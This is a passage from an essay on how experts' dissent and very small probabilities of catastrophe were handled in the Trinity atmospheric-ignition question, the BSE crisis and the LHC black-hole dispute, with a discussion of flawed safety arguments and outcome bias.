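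The physicists' first reactions differed sharply. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately, and later told Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that before the test he was completely certain the catastrophe wouldn't happen. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was much more worried. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Robert Oppenheimer decided to continue because Germany might be building a bomb too, and to estimate the danger as they went.

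Teller worked on the answer himself, with Emil Konopinski and a colleague named Marvin. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceeded the gains. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their report dates from 1946, the year after the test, although a forum post, *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, puts it six months before the test, so it is unclear how much of the final argument the project's leaders had seen when they went ahead.

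Bethe also had an argument that didn't depend on those calculations. In an old article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists posted online in 2020, he argues that nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than inside a star, and that even in the sun they are so slow that its carbon would take several million years to run out.

The often-quoted risk of "three in a million" comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. In Nautilus's version, three in a million was the highest risk he would accept. The two numbers differ by a factor of nine, and only the first is an estimate of the danger, so "three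 in a million" should not be used as one. When another writer repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was simply impossible. He had been more cautious just after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was making a value judgement. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Physicists could calculate whether the risk was below the limit, but they had no special authority to choose that limit. The people exposed included everyone in neutral countries, and nobody could ask them because the project was secret. Compton reportedly compared the danger with life under the Nazis, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so anyone relying on that comparison then needed another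 reason to accept the risk.

The dissent reached the people in charge, and the man who raised the alarm helped to investigate it, which is much better treatment than most dissenters can expect. The leaders could have cancelled the test at any time, but an ignition would have been irreversible.

### Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, 1988–96

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. In 1988 the British government set up a working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on its implications. In February 1989 the working party concluded that the risk to humans was remote, but added, in words quoted by The Independent, that if this was wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease from cattle. The human form has killed fewer than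 200 people in Britain, but nobody could have known in 1989 that it would kill so few.

The working party called the risk "remote" without giving a number, so we can't say how far its estimate was from its critics'. The word could describe both A's 0.01% and D's 1% in the safeguard example. Keeping visibly sick cattle out of the food supply was a cheap precaution, so even a remote risk could justify it. According to The Telegraph, the later inquiry thought officials could have decided this without a working party, using the information they already had.

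Dissenting scientists had little influence on how the government handled BSE. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds, was the best known of those who warned publicly that it might infect people. The Scientist's *BSE Inquiry Out in the Open* reports that ministers responded only to scientific fact and so ignored early warnings that nobody could substantiate. Neither Southwood nor his three colleagues had done active research on this family of diseases. A review in the London Review of Books adds that experts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had only a marginal role despite their extraordinary expertise. In effect, the government assumed that beef was safe until somebody proved otherwise, and proof was bound to come late because the disease takes years to appear.

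The working party's caveat disappeared as its advice moved from scientists to the public. Most officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, but they "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude", in the inquiry's words, quoted by The Independent. They therefore told people that beef was safe. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2001), a speaker complained that this official line left no room for the possibility that another view might be valid.

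Reassurance can also weaken the precautions a government takes. The government had banned certain cattle offal, but the inquiry found that officials had introduced some measures badly and failed to enforce them properly. A slaughterhouse worker who keeps hearing that beef is safe has little reason to remove every piece of risky tissue.

The government could have changed its policy whenever new evidence arrived. In 1990 a cat developed a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might infect other species. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reports that the inquiry criticised Keith Meldrum, the chief veterinary officer, for giving the minister the impression that a connection was unlikely. If the working party had said in 1989 that a case in another species would change its view, officials would have found the cat's illness harder to dismiss.

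Lord Phillips led the inquiry, which published its findings in 16 volumes in October 2000. Every volume mentions the working party, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). The Health Foundation's summary says the inquiry found that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left people feeling betrayed. The inquiry recommended taking reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks and being open about them. Phillips also thought that ministers should make policy themselves rather than let their advisers' conclusions determine it.

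### The Large Hadron Collider, 2008

The Large Hadron Collider makes protons collide at nearly the speed of light. If space has hidden extra dimensions, as some theories propose, the collisions might produce microscopic black holes. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) follows the dispute over whether one could grow until it consumed the Earth.

CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, published a safety study in 2003 that relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that tiny black holes evaporate almost immediately. Nobody has observed this evaporation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had supported the prediction, wrote with a colleague that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit the radiation that would make them evaporate. He later said that critics of the collider had missed his point, because physics would have to be very strange for black holes not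 to evaporate. CERN still needed a stronger argument, and in 2008 it published Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, which draws heavily on evidence from cosmic rays. Four of the five authors worked at CERN.

CERN treated two of its critics very differently. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that the Earth might last only slightly more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. CERN arranged for comment from a gravity specialist, who called the argument invalid and inconsistent. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, made the more modest claim that the evidence left some risk of catastrophe. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose calculations supported CERN's report, replied within 19 days to one of his two arguments. According to Johnson, they had not replied to the other by late 2009.

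The official wording became more confident at each stage, much as it had with BSE. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". Using that analysis, Ellis and his colleagues found "no conceivable danger". CERN's scientific policy committee then claimed that they had excluded any possibility of danger.

Opponents sued in several countries, but by the end of 2009 no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. A Swiss court dismissed a case because CERN has legal immunity there, and a judge in Hawaii dismissed another for lack of jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a short email that gave no reasons. Johnson suggests a judge who can't check the physics could still ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, and whether they had reasons to overlook a danger.

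CERN's experts considered the risk insignificant, and CERN in effect treated it as zero. Plaga proposed increasing the collider's energy in small steps, which would have left some room to stop. CERN eventually started at half the planned energy, but only after an electrical fault had damaged the machine. Small steps would help only if a dangerous black hole could be detected in time. In some scenarios that Giddings and Mangano examined, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth.

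### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised an objection that doesn't require any particular theory of black holes. An expert who calculates a tiny risk has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

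Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the calculated risk. The same two assumptions hardly affect larger risks:

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
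|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| One in a million | Two in a million |
| One in a billion | One in a million |
| One in 10⁴⁰ | One in a million |

The last row is close to a real claim. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Once a calculated risk is this small, reducing it further makes no practical difference. We would learn more by looking for mistakes in the argument.

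Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Nine years after Trinity, physicists from the same laboratory predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model had left out lithium-7's contribution, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The safety case for an earlier American collider also contained a flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had run for five years.

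Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overconfident to assume such a low figure without further argument, and wanted people from outside physics to help assess it.

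Expert A in the safeguard example could do the same calculation. Suppose A allows a 10% chance that the argument behind the 0.01% estimate is wrong, and would accept E's 20% in that case. A's probability then rises to about 2.01%, just above the break-even probability, so A should recommend buying the safeguard.

### The physicists' reply

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues estimate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion.

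This comparison has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore turn to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed many of these stars, but astronomers can see that the stars are still there.

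This evidence matters for the formula because it still counts if Hawking was wrong about evaporation. Ord and colleagues accept that several arguments are stronger together than any one alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaporation argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing. If it fails, a second argument, about electric charge, has a one in ten chance of failing too. If both fail, the argument from stars also has a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in 100,000. If catastrophe then has a one in a thousand chance, the total risk is one in 100 million, or 65 expected deaths, compared with one in a million, or 6,500 expected deaths, with the evaporation argument alone.

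The arguments have to be reasonably independent for this to work. Those for the LHC share authors and some theory, so a single misunderstanding could affect more than one. But a flaw in the safety case doesn't make a disaster likely. The collider would still have to produce black holes that were stable and neutral and grew quickly without destroying the stars. The chance of all that could easily be far below one in a thousand. I think the physicists' case was strong, but Ord and colleagues were right that the claim of "no conceivable danger" went beyond what anyone could show.

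Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, acting seems no more dangerous than not acting, so the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts like dropping a pencil. Rendall gave much the same answer when he defended precaution. Critics of the collider did propose a mechanism, so their warning deserved an answer.

### Which disputes a calculation can settle

A calculation can settle a dispute if both sides accept the theory behind it and the answer stays the same under the worst plausible assumptions. The work on atmospheric ignition nearly met both conditions. Teller and Bethe agreed on how air gains and loses heat, so they needed only an upper limit on the reaction rate for nitrogen, not its true value. Bethe's comparison with stars gave them a separate check. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" predicts that even with much larger bombs than those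 under consideration, hot electrons would lose still more energy to light, which would rule out a chain reaction.

Nobody could do the same for BSE in 1989, because there was no accepted theory from which to calculate whether a cattle disease would infect people. Assuming the worst would have meant predicting an epidemic. The government needed to run experiments and monitor other species closely, with cheap protective measures in place while it waited for the results.

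The collider lies between these cases. Physicists could calculate how a black hole would behave under a given theory, but the critics doubted the theory, so a more precise calculation would not have answered their objection. The argument from observations of old stars was more useful because it depended less on whether black holes evaporate.

Somebody may have to decide even when no calculation can settle a dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the danger from AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when NASA dismissed a warning from the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues. The engineers had to rely on their own judgement, without large trials. The paper argues that decision-makers have to use rough, contested probabilities like theirs.

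### Why a safe outcome proves so little

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that is only weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Suppose one physicist had put the chance of ignition at three in a million and another at 1%, and we thought each equally likely to be right. The safe test would lower the second physicist's chance of being right only from 50% to 49.7%. The calculation done beforehand made the test defensible, regardless of the outcome.

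John Ellis, who co-wrote CERN's report, told colleagues in August 2008 that within weeks, once the collider was working, they would know the report was right. Johnson points out that a slow-growing black hole would go unnoticed for far longer. The LHC has run close to its full planned energy since 2015, which counts strongly against Rössler's five-year estimate but has almost no bearing on a process that takes 300,000 years.

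A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. The BSE working party could have been right to call the risk remote, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The stronger criticism is that officials removed the working party's caveat and failed to enforce precautions, mistakes they could have avoided without knowing that people would die.

We also can't judge warnings by the ones we remember. An ignored warning that comes true leads to an inquiry, while people forget most warnings that come to nothing. Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings and 1% of them are right. If we remember all ten disasters but only one in a hundred of the 990 false alarms, about half of the warnings we remember will have been right. False alarms that led to costly precautions, such as the swine flu vaccination programme, are easier to remember and make warnings seem less reliable than they are. Successful precautions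 are easy to miss, because nobody sees the disaster they prevented.

The historical record cannot include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this problem in the safety case for the earlier American collider, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions were safe. People will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The evidence from white dwarfs largely avoids the problem, because a black hole could have destroyed one of those stars without harming anybody on Earth.
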